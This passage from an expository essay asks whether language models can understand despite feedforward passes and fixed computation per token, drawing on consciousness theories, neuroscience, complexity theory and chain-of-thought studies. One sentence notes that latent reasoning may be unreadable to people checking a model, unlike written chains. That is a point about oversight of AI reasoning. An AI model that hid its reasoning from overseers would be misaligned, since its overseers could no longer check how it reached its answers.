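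### Why consciousness researchers care about loops

The idea that one-way processing lacks something essential comes largely from two theories of consciousness, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains and compares. The first is Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory. When you look at an apple, activity sweeps from lower to higher areas of your visual cortex and extracts features such as colour and shape. According to Lamme, you consciously see the apple only when the higher areas send signals back to the lower ones.

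Some of Lamme's evidence comes from experiments that show people two pictures in quick succession, perhaps 40 milliseconds apart. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* explains that people don't consciously see the first picture, though it still sets off a forward sweep. Lamme thinks they miss it because the sweep from the second picture suppresses the feedback from the first.

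The other theory is Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. Tononi starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and tries to work out what a physical system must be like to have them. His measure of consciousness, Φ (phi), is roughly the amount of influence a system has on itself as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately. To calculate it, one looks for the division into parts that loses the least of this influence. A feedforward network has no signals from its later half to its earlier half, so a division that blocks signals in that direction loses nothing, and Φ is zero.

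Φ depends on the physical system, so the theory applies to the chips a model runs on rather than to a diagram of its layers. Adding loops to a language model's software would not necessarily raise Φ.

If either theory is correct, it gives a reason to doubt that language models are conscious. Chalmers considers the lack of recurrence one of the stronger objections to consciousness in such models, but adds that they have a limited form of recurrence because they read back their own output. Neither theory implies, however, that a feedforward system must be unintelligent. Chandaria and colleagues write that recurrent processing theory predicts that purely feedforward networks will remain unconscious however intelligent they become. *Consciousness* (2014), which defends integrated information theory, allows that a feedforward system could behave just like a person for a limited time and pass the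 Turing test without experiencing anything.

Some experimental evidence also separates consciousness from competence. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people had to say which way an arrow pointed. Just before it appeared, the experimenters flashed another arrow too briefly for anyone to see. People responded faster when the two arrows pointed the same way, so their brains had registered the hidden arrow's direction without awareness. If Lamme is right that the hidden arrow caused only a forward sweep, then one-way processing can distinguish left from right. That is a very small achievement, but it counts against the claim that one-way processing can't achieve anything intelligent.

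Someone who uses these theories to deny that a system understands must also claim that anything that understands is conscious, or find a separate reason why understanding needs loops. Such a reason might come from the work of Chandaria and colleagues, who regard consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle but find that many features linked to consciousness are also useful for general intelligence. Loops might be one of these features.

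The history of language models counts against a strict requirement for internal loops, however. Most language models were recurrent, with the loops that critics ask for, until the transformer replaced them. The recurrent models couldn't explain a lease, and transformers can. Transformers have also had far more training, so loops may still be useful, but the comparison shows that they are not enough.

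### Unrolling a two-unit loop

There is a more general reason to doubt that intelligence requires loops. If a recurrent network runs for a limited number of steps, we can build a feedforward network that does the same thing.

Consider a smoke alarm with two units, A and B. At each step, a sensor sends A the signal x, which is 1 if there is smoke and 0 if there isn't. A then updates, and B copies it:

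A = 1 if x + B ≥ 1, otherwise 0

B = A

B starts at 0. If the sensor detects smoke at the first step, A becomes 1 and so does B. At the second step the smoke has gone, but B's signal keeps A at 1, and the same happens at the third. The loop stores the information that there was smoke.

To unroll the loop over three steps, we make a copy of both units for each step and connect them in a line:

A₁ → B₁ → A₂ → B₂ → A₃ → B₃

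The first sensor reading goes to A₁, the second to A₂ and the third to A₃. Signals now travel only forwards, but B₃ gives the same output as the looped alarm for all eight possible series of readings. The new network has six units and five connections between them, while the original had two of each. In general, unrolling a network of n units over T steps takes n × T units.

Supporters of integrated information theory accept this equivalence. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a looped network and a feedforward network that produce the same outputs from the same inputs for at least four steps. According to the theory, only the looped network is conscious.

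Doerig and colleagues turn the equivalence into an argument against such theories:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on what people report about their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two systems apart without looking inside them.
4. Researchers can't assume from the start that a particular kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which kinds do.
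5. So a theory that makes consciousness depend on loops is either false or impossible to test.

They imagine a surgeon replacing the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same signals as the tissue it replaced, so the rest of her brain works as before. She still says that she enjoys the sound of rain and still understands what people tell her. A defender of the theory must either accept that she hears as she did before, which would make the theory false, or insist that her hearing has changed although no experiment could detect it.

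The fourth premise is the easiest to reject. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers could disrupt loops in their own brains with magnetic pulses and notice whether their experience changed. *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) had already replied to earlier critics that a causal structure theory separates consciousness from everything measurable, so we couldn't even trust people's reports of their experience.

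We can ask about intelligence without settling that dispute. Like the woman whose neurons surgeons replaced with silicon, this woman keeps all her abilities, so a critic who says that she no longer understands what she hears needs a reason other than lost ability.

### Does the unrolled network only imitate the loop?

Block's lookup-table machine also gave the right outputs, yet it seemed unintelligent. Usher and colleagues use the machine to argue that the unfolding argument proves too much. If researchers may look only at inputs and outputs, they can't tell a thinking person from a lookup table, and they can't test any theory about how minds process information.

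This is a good objection to judging minds by behaviour alone, but it doesn't apply to the unrolled alarm, which is not a lookup table. A₂ adds the second reading to the signal from B₁, just as A adds it to the signal from B. The unrolled network performs every calculation in the loop, in the same order. The only difference is that the loop reuses its two units, while the unrolled network uses each unit once. Similarly, a teacher who solves a long division on a small whiteboard, wiping it after every line, has done the division, and so has a colleague who writes each line on a fresh sheet of paper.

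Doerig and colleagues also rely on a broader theorem, that a large enough feedforward network can approximate almost any function. A network built that way needn't follow the same steps as the loop, so one would have to examine how it works before comparing it with the teacher's colleague.

Another reply is that unrolling a brain would take far too many neurons. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that "supra-astronomical resources" might be necessary to unroll a human brain over even a few hundred milliseconds. That seems too pessimistic if it is enough to copy the brain once per millisecond. A second of activity would then take a thousand brains' worth of neurons, and a life of 80 years about 2.5 trillion. This is wildly impractical, but the number of neurons grows only in proportion to time, whereas Block's table grows exponentially.

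In *Going in circles is the way forward*, Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) describe strong evidence that the visual cortex of primates uses loops, and argue that evolution favoured them because reusing the same neurons saves space, wiring and energy. Doerig and colleagues say that brains have loops because a brain has to fit inside a skull. Engineers have more room, so they can build very deep one-way (feedforward) networks instead. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte report that some of these networks, built to recognise images, become equivalent to looped (recurrent) ones if certain groups of connections have identical strengths. When researchers imposed this restriction during training, the networks performed about as well as before, so a deep one-way network may be doing much the same thing as a loop.

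Unrolling also fixes the number of steps in advance. The six-unit network cannot take a fourth sensor reading, but the original alarm could keep taking readings all night. A language model would also be limited to a fixed number of steps if it consisted of a single forward pass. Because it takes its own output tokens as input, it can run the same layers again for as long as its context window allows. The whole system is therefore recurrent, and each turn of its loop is one feedforward pass.

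The twins can also behave differently when something changes. If a fault cuts the connection from B back to A, the looped alarm forgets smoke at every step. In the unrolled version, a fault between B₁ and A₂ leaves the connection between B₂ and A₃ intact, so the alarm still remembers smoke from the second step. When the alarms learn, a useful change to one connection in the loop has to be repeated in every copy in the unrolled version, which is a disadvantage if intelligence includes learning efficiently. A language model avoids part of this problem because every pass uses the same parameters, so an improvement to one of them affects every later token.

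A transformer can also manage without a loop in some cases where the alarm needs one. Remembering an early signal was a standard challenge for recurrent networks in the 1990s. Mozer and colleagues call it trivial for a transformer, which can look back at the signal in its stored text. They still think loops inside the network would help it keep track of a changing situation, such as what Fred is doing at the bank. If they are right, adding loops should measurably improve models' performance on such tasks.

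### Cerebellum, birds and divided brains

Every animal that people credit with understanding has a brain full of feedback loops, so biology offers no clear case of understanding without them. Biologists can still test narrower claims about wiring.

The cerebellum is the closest thing to a large feedforward network in the human brain, because signals pass through it mostly in one direction. Usher and colleagues cite it as evidence for the importance of loops, since it seems to have no particular role in consciousness. The woman born without one could also still understand her doctors. But according to AI Impacts, the cerebellum also differs from the cortex in its cell types and general organisation, so we can't tell which difference matters. The cerebellum contributes to thought by exchanging signals with the cortex. A one-way network can evidently be a useful part of a larger loop, as a forward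 pass is in a language model.

Comparing birds with mammals can help show whether intelligence requires the architecture of the mammalian cortex. The two lineages separated about 300 million years ago. Most of our cortex has six layers, and its neurons are also organised into vertical columns. According to AI Impacts, the bird pallium has neither, and its neurons are grouped in clusters. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to pull insects out of holes, which few mammals could do. If the description is right, solving problems of this kind does not require layers or columns.

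Bird and mammal brains may differ less than they seem to. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in the brains of pigeons and barn owls and found that connections in sensory areas of the pallium run in two perpendicular directions, much as they do in our cortex. Perhaps birds and mammals arrived at similar circuits with different arrangements of cells. Either way, a bird's pallium has plenty of loops, so crows are a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires six layers, but not to the claim that it requires recurrence.

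Other critics might say that understanding requires all parts of a system to be closely connected. Human brains differ greatly in this respect. The corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million fibres, is the main link between the two halves of the cortex, and about one person in 4,000 is born without all or part of it. Some of them have serious disabilities, often along with other brain abnormalities, but many have normal IQ scores, hold jobs and raise families. They tend to be slower at complicated, unfamiliar problems and may miss the point of a joke. In 2011 Michael Tyszka and colleagues scanned eight adults who had no corpus callosum and found that activity in the two halves of their brains was still coordinated in nearly the usual way, apparently because signals were taking other routes.

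Split-brain patients lost the connection later in life, when surgeons cut it to control severe epilepsy. In experiments by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, a patient looked at the centre of a screen while a word such as "spoon" flashed on the left. Signals from that side go to the right half of the brain, which in most people can't speak. The patient would say he had seen nothing, but his left hand, which the right half controls, could pick out a spoon by touch. Outside the laboratory, these patients could usually hold a conversation and manage their lives much as before.

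Later results complicate the idea of two separate minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report shapes on either side of the screen, aloud or with either hand. But the patients couldn't tell whether a shape on the left matched one on the right.

These patients understand a great deal, so understanding doesn't require a thick cable between the halves of a brain. Cutting it prevents them from combining certain pieces of information, but an experimenter has to ask the right question to notice. Gemini had the same kind of trouble with the river bank. Its advice about footwear showed no sign of the problem, which appeared only when the user asked about the cash machine.

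## Fixed or variable computation per token

People can spend a few seconds on an easy question and weeks on a hard one. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun argued that language models' reasoning is "very, very primitive" because they can't do this. He said a model does the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to answer.

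A model that answers immediately with one word runs the same layers once whether it is asked if 15 is prime or if 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is. People took much longer to settle the second question. The French friar Marin Mersenne thought in 1644 that the number was prime, and the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed only in 1876 that it isn't. A model may have read about Mersenne's number, but for a number of that size that nobody has written about, it would have to do all the work in one pass.

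LeCun's argument was about reasoning and planning, so a critic who uses it against understanding has to add that anything that understands can put more effort into harder questions. LeCun qualified his claim by saying that a model's computation is either constant or proportional to the number of tokens in its answer. The second case matters because a model with no limit on how much it can write before answering also has no limit on how much it can compute.

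### Operations, depth and stopping

The argument combines claims about how many operations a model performs, how many it can perform one after another (its serial depth), and whether it can decide when to stop. Adding up 1,000 numbers, for example, takes 999 additions however the work is organised. One person has to do them in sequence, so the serial depth is 999. A crowd can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. If nobody knows how many numbers are coming, someone also has to decide when the total is final.

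To produce one token, a language model needs roughly this many operations:

2P + 4 × L × d × t

P is the number of active parameters, and each is used in one multiplication and one addition. The remaining operations are for attention. L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors that attention compares, and t is the number of tokens in the text so far. At each layer, comparing the new token with an earlier one takes about 2d operations, and collecting information from it takes another 2d.

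For LLaMA 3.1 405B, 2P is the 810 billion operations that the man in Searle's room would have to do by hand. The model has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, so the second term, for attention, adds about 8.3 million operations for every token already in the text. This adds 1% when the text is 1,000 tokens long and roughly doubles the total at 100,000. The computation per token therefore varies with the length of the text, but not with the difficulty of the question. A token at the end of a long list of receipts takes more computation than one at the end of a short riddle. Kimi K2.5 chooses different experts for different tokens, but always the same number of them. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that this design saves computation without adding depth.

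Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated limits on the serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models. They broke each calculation into operations on at most two numbers, then looked for the longest series in which every operation has to wait for the one before. For the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, the series has at most

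11,322 + 20 × log₂(T)

operations, where T is the length of the text in tokens. That comes to 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. The model performs more than 50 billion operations for each token, so it does nearly all of them side by side. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

Each pass through a model always ends at the last layer, so the model can't stop early or run longer within a pass. It can stop between passes, because one of the tokens it can produce marks the end of its text. A model that writes a chain of thought also controls when its answer begins. LeCun was therefore right about the depth of a single pass, and nearly right about the operations per token. Whether a model does more computation on harder questions depends on whether it writes more. In early 2024 most models began answering at once, so a request for a long poem got far more computation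 than a yes-or-no question about a huge number.

### What one pass can compute

Computer scientists have tried to work out which problems a transformer cannot solve in one pass because the pass has a fixed depth. They compare the transformer with a circuit, meaning a network of simple gates with no loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count.

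TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth, regardless of input length, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the network have a number of digits that grows only with the logarithm of the input length n. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit that does the same job. Attention has to average n numbers, which majority gates can do in a fixed number of steps. A fixed number of layers therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth, as TC⁰ requires.

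TC⁰ includes sorting, multiplication and multi-digit addition, so the theorem doesn't support Yuan and colleagues' use of multi-digit addition as an example of something transformers can't do in one pass. On paper, we add from right to left, carrying as we go, but a circuit can work out all the carries at once. A column receives a carry if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and the circuit can check this for every column at the same time. If a model adds badly in one pass, the reason must be something other than the limit to TC⁰.

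To show that a problem is out of reach, one has to prove that it lies outside TC⁰, and nobody has done this for the most interesting problems. Most experts believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of n. But Kolaitis and Sengupta listed this as an open question in August 2026. If the two classes were the same, the theorem would not rule out any problem in P.

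In 2024 Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved, without relying on such a conjecture, that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence if the text is long enough. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that for a real model with 28 layers, the number of tokens needed would have more than 10³⁴ digits. The TC⁰ theorem is also about what happens as texts grow without limit, so it doesn't identify any question of ordinary length that a particular model can't answer.

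### Following a chain of pointers

Imagine eight numbered boxes, each containing a slip of paper with the number of another box:

1→6, 2→4, 3→8, 4→7, 5→3, 6→2, 7→5, 8→1

Starting at box 1 and following five slips leads to boxes 6, 2, 4, 7 and finally 5. Computer scientists call this pointer chasing.

The obvious method for a single pass uses one layer per pointer. The first layer looks up box 1 and finds 6, the next looks up box 6 and finds 2, and so on. A model with 60 layers could then follow about 60 pointers.

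A better method works on all the boxes at once. The first round computes where two steps lead from every box, which gives box 2 for box 1 and box 7 for box 2. The second round combines these two results to show that four steps from box 1 lead to box 7. One more lookup gives box 5, after three rounds instead of five. Because each round doubles the distance, ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 pointers. (Tokens in a language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so the input would have to repeat the list several times.) But the number of rounds still grows with the number of pointers, while the number of layers is fixed.

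A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds, but that would disprove a conjecture in complexity theory. A computer can chase pointers with very little memory, since it has to remember only the current box and the number of steps left. Pointer chasing is also as hard as any problem in L, the class of problems that can be solved with so little memory. A fixed-depth method would therefore put all of L inside TC⁰, which few experts expect.

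The problem becomes easy if the model can write down each step. It writes "6", then looks up box 6 and writes "2", and continues with "4", "7" and "5". Each pass does only one lookup, so the same few layers can follow any number of pointers, using one token per pointer. People do much the same with a long chain, following 50 slips with a finger because they can't see at a glance where the slips lead.

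*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem on small transformers, most with four layers. Each model read a series of instructions for rearranging five objects and had to state their combined effect, which could be any of 60 arrangements. Models that wrote the running result after each instruction solved the problem at every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased these running results just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer without writing running results did well only on short series, though extra layers let them handle longer ones.

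With the same doubling method, four layers could in principle have combined 16 instructions, and 60 layers could have combined more than any text could contain. In practice, how much a model can compute in one pass depends on the methods it has learned, which can achieve much less than its layers allow.

### What a chain of thought adds

Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Some of the results use a simplified form of attention.

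| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| about log n | still only those in TC⁰ |
| about n | all those that take about n steps, and none that take more than about n² |
| up to any fixed power of n | exactly those in P |
| no limit | everything a computer can solve |

The proofs show how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. At each step, the model writes down which symbol the machine leaves on the tape and which way it moves, so the text serves as the memory. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the model adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was in the same place, and copies the symbol it left there. The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

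Kurtulush had three models from 2024 answer questions from five standard tests, once with a written chain of thought and once with room for little more than the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the chain of thought.

| Test | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
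| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The chain made a very large difference in mathematics and hardly any in general knowledge and school science. This is roughly what we would expect if written steps provide serial depth, since remembering which planet is largest doesn't take a series of steps. However, Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen some of the science and general-knowledge questions in training. The programming results are harder to interpret because a program is itself a text with many steps, so the models never really answered in one pass. It is unclear why the chain made the smallest model so much worse at programming.

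Kurtulush links the mathematics results to the theory by treating these problems as among the hardest in P. But a GSM8K problem takes only two to eight steps, which a circuit of fixed depth can easily do. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why Llama 8B got only 14% right without writing out its steps. A better explanation is that it was never trained to do several steps of arithmetic in a single pass.

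Later models can do more in one pass. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. The tasks they can complete without a chain of thought have kept getting longer, though about half as fast as the software tasks they can complete with one. Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Models still fail at some surprising tasks without it. For example, a commenter on the post reports that GPT-5.5 can't reliably count down from a number while replacing each multiple of 7 with a word.

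He and colleagues also altered finished chains from reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, before the models gave their answers. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. Part of the loss occurs because a finished chain usually states the answer. The experiment shows that the models depend on what they have written, but it does not show how many of the steps they needed.

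### Computing longer without writing

Engineers have also built networks that vary their computation internally. In 2016 Alex Graves of Google DeepMind described adaptive computation time, a method for recurrent networks. After each step on an input, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, and it stops once the sum of these numbers reaches a threshold just below 1. If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, it stops after the third step. Training penalises extra steps, so the network learns to take them only where they help. When Graves's network predicted text one character at a time, it took more steps where the next character was hard to guess, such as at the start of a new word.

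A less demanding way to give a transformer more computation is to add meaningless pause tokens, such as a row of dots, before it has to answer. The dots add operations, because the model processes every one of them, but they add no serial depth, because they don't depend on the model's earlier results. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a very large number of pause tokens leaves a transformer within TC⁰. Pause tokens can help with work that the model can do in parallel. In the pointer example, they would let the model look up more boxes at once, but they wouldn't give it more rounds of lookups.

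A looped transformer gets extra rounds of computation by sending its results through the same layers again. Other models use latent reasoning, feeding a whole vector back into the network instead of choosing a token. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show that both can need far fewer rounds than a written chain. The number of rounds depends on the longest series of steps that must be done in order, whereas a written chain may need a token for every step. With 1,000 pointers, that could mean about ten loops instead of 1,000 tokens. Written chains have the advantage that the model picks tokens partly at random, which lets it estimate a quantity by sampling in some cases where an exact count would take far too long.

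Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that people can read a written chain of reasoning to check how a model reached its answer, but may not be able to read the series of vectors produced by latent reasoning.

Spending more computation on harder questions is not enough for understanding, since a very short program that doesn't understand numbers can do it. The program looks for a factor of a number by trying 2, then 3, then 4 and so on, and stops when it finds one. Given 15, it stops at its second attempt. Given Mersenne's number, 2^67 − 1, it stops after nearly 194 million attempts, at 193,707,721.

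### Is chain of thought a trick?

LeCun has since dismissed chain of thought as a trick. In the interview he said he would prefer a system that forms an abstract representation of its answer, improves it until a scoring function rates it highly, and only then puts it into words. He compared this to deciding what to say before choosing whether to say it in French or English. He said language models can search for a good answer only by generating many texts and picking the best, which he called "horribly inefficient".

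He also predicted that a system able to devote more resources to complex problems would not work by predicting tokens. Reasoning models, the first of which appeared later in 2024, can devote more resources to complex problems and still work by predicting tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, developers reward these models for correct answers and penalise them for wrong ones, and the models learn which approaches succeed. They also learn how much to write. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared the costs of running reasoning models on a range of tests and found that reasoning, as opposed to the question or the answer, made up a median of 94.7% of the cost. OpenAI's models worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, far longer than a model needs to find a synonym.

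Users can often choose how much effort a model makes. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips, reports that raising this setting from 25 to 100 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. But the user's choice may not determine how long a model reasons. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tried three effort settings on two of OpenAI's open models and found that the length of their reasoning depended much more on the problem than on the setting, which made little difference overall and almost none in arithmetic. They conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, and that the models learned during training how much to write for each kind of problem.

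Reasoning models don't always match the amount of text they generate to the problem. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes tests of ten such models. Most generated more text as tasks became harder. When researchers combined two unrelated problems into one question, the models should have generated about as much text as they did for the two separately in total, but none did.

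LeCun can fairly say that the network hasn't changed. Each token still takes about the same amount of computation, whether it is the crucial step in a proof or the word "the", and this is wasteful. But a woman who multiplies 4,837 by 692 on paper uses the same kind of trick. She breaks the problem into steps she can do at once, such as 7 × 2, and writes down the results so that she doesn't have to remember them. Nobody concludes from this that she can't multiply. A better-designed machine that reached the same answers with a tenth of the computation would be worth building, but it wouldn't show that the wasteful one had failed to reason.

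### How much people understand at once

The claim that understanding requires variable computation also has to apply to people, who often have to understand things quickly. In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained an animal. People were right about 94% of the time. Because pressing or releasing a button takes time, the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, this activity already differed depending on whether the photograph contained an animal.

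Neurons are slow, so this leaves time for very few steps. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard reasoned that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and that people can recognise a picture or a word in roughly half a second. If each response takes 5 milliseconds, then

500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100

and the brain must manage with about 100 steps in a row. This became known as the 100-step rule. By the same reckoning, telling that a photograph contains an animal takes about 30. Neurons and layers do different amounts of work, so we can't compare these figures directly with the 61 layers of Kimi K2.5, but people evidently do a great deal within a small serial depth.

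Following speech surely counts as understanding, even if recognising a cat doesn't. At 180 words a minute, a listener has a third of a second for each word, and she can't make a lecturer slow down for the difficult ones. She still understands most of what she hears immediately. A critic may answer that she could think for longer if she had to, and that this ability is what matters. More time does let a person understand more, but some understanding needs very little. Someone who could never spend more than half a second on anything would still understand "your coat is on fire", though he would never follow a long proof.

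Chess players use both kinds of thinking. LeCun said that an experienced player can beat a beginner without really thinking, by recognising patterns, but plays much better against an equal when there is time to consider the options. In 2004 the psychologist Bruce Burns compared players' ordinary ratings with their results at blitz chess, which allows about 5% of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the differences in rating, so most of the difference in skill between strong and weak players remains when they have to move almost at once.

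Fixed computation can also produce strong chess. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to rate each legal move in a single pass, without looking at the positions that might follow. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating in online games against people. By LeCun's criterion, its moves involve no reasoning, and perhaps that is right. But then much of a grandmaster's blitz play involves no reasoning either, and we don't usually deny that grandmasters understand chess while they play blitz.

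### Do models and people slow down on the same problems?

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles about how one grid of coloured squares changes into another. They timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while the grid puzzles took the most of both. According to Hu and Wang, the correlation between people's times and the tokens of one model, DeepSeek-R1, was 0.97 across the seven types of problem. Among problems of the same type, it averaged 0.57.

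The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because it rests on only seven averages. The second means that the number of tokens the model uses accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32), which is still a substantial match for a model that nobody trained to match those times.

Question length could explain part of this correlation, since longer questions take people longer to read and might lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length in a task about finding the best explanation, and still found a clear correlation for one of OpenAI's open models. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that the length of three models' reasoning predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions.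 However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match when the task involved made-up words.

Ivan Vankov and colleagues objected that models sometimes write at length about 2 + 2, which suggests that they are habitually wordy rather than responding to difficulty. Hu and Wang therefore compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, for example with and without carrying. The harder version had more reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons, so wordiness can't be the whole explanation. Models might also copy the length of human solutions, which tend to be longer for harder problems. But the average correlation with human times falls from 0.64 to 0.34 when developers train a smaller model to imitate a reasoning model's chains instead of rewarding it for correct answers, which is some evidence against this explanation.

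The results contradict LeCun's premise as it applies to reasoning models, because these models use more computation on questions that people find harder. This does not show that models and people solve the problems in the same way, because the factor-finding program also takes longest on numbers that people find hard.

People and models differ more in when they stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed some of de Varda's data and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failures. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones and contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm". Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model result compares different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model.

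Some of the people who failed had made only a few changes to the grid, which suggests they gave up early, while others worked hard and still got it wrong. Perhaps models carry on because their training rewards correct answers but gives little or no reward for saving effort. LeCun complained that a model uses no more computation on an impossible question than on a simple one. But the intelligent response to an impossible question is to notice that more thinking won't help, and stop.

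## Internal models, or how the answer is produced

We can learn little about how a system answers a question from how long it takes. Many people say that a language model "only predicts the next word" and so can't understand anything. This objection would apply to a model of any size, running on any material and with any wiring, because it concerns what the system computes.

### The octopus and the parrot

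In 2020 Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it eventually cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place. It can manage small talk. But when the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with the sticks she has, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

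The next year, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. According to Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the phrase originally stood for a broad critique of the models' size, training data and social harms, but people now use it as a complete account of what the models are. Lin objects that this leaves out the models' later training and the products that let them search or run programs.

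Today's models give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they have read far more than two islanders' small talk. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice wouldn't show a grasp of meaning either, since the octopus has never met a bear. The philosopher Cheryl Chen similarly says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world". This demand for grounding doesn't support the claim that predicting words rules out understanding, because a robot that learned from a camera could be well grounded and still produce its output one predicted token at a time.

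The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that people who raise the objection confuse the task that shaped a system with how it works. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander also says that the brain seems to learn largely by predicting its next sensory signals, and that a child who learns arithmetic this way is still doing addition.

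He illustrates this with Anthropic's research on how its model Claude decides where to end a line of text. A line break is a token, so Claude is predicting the next token when it makes this decision. To do so, it represents the number of characters so far as a position on a spiral curve in six dimensions, and rotates such curves to compare the count with the line length.

Not every scientist accepts this picture of the brain, but Alexander's main point doesn't depend on it. LOOK-UP and EQUATION both "only predict how far things fall", one from a table and the other from a formula. Likewise, the training task doesn't determine what a language model does internally.

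Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use the term "etiological strategy" for arguments that explain a model's humanlike behaviour by its causal history, so that we no longer need to suppose a mind behind it. They think these arguments weaken the case for a mind but often assume their conclusion. "It learned to predict text, so it doesn't understand" works only if understanding doesn't help to predict text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective story that ends with the words "the murderer is". A good way to predict the name that follows is to work out who did it.

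### Concepts and facts inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as grasping connections and ask which connections researchers have found inside trained networks. They distinguish three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, and principled understanding connects many facts through a rule.

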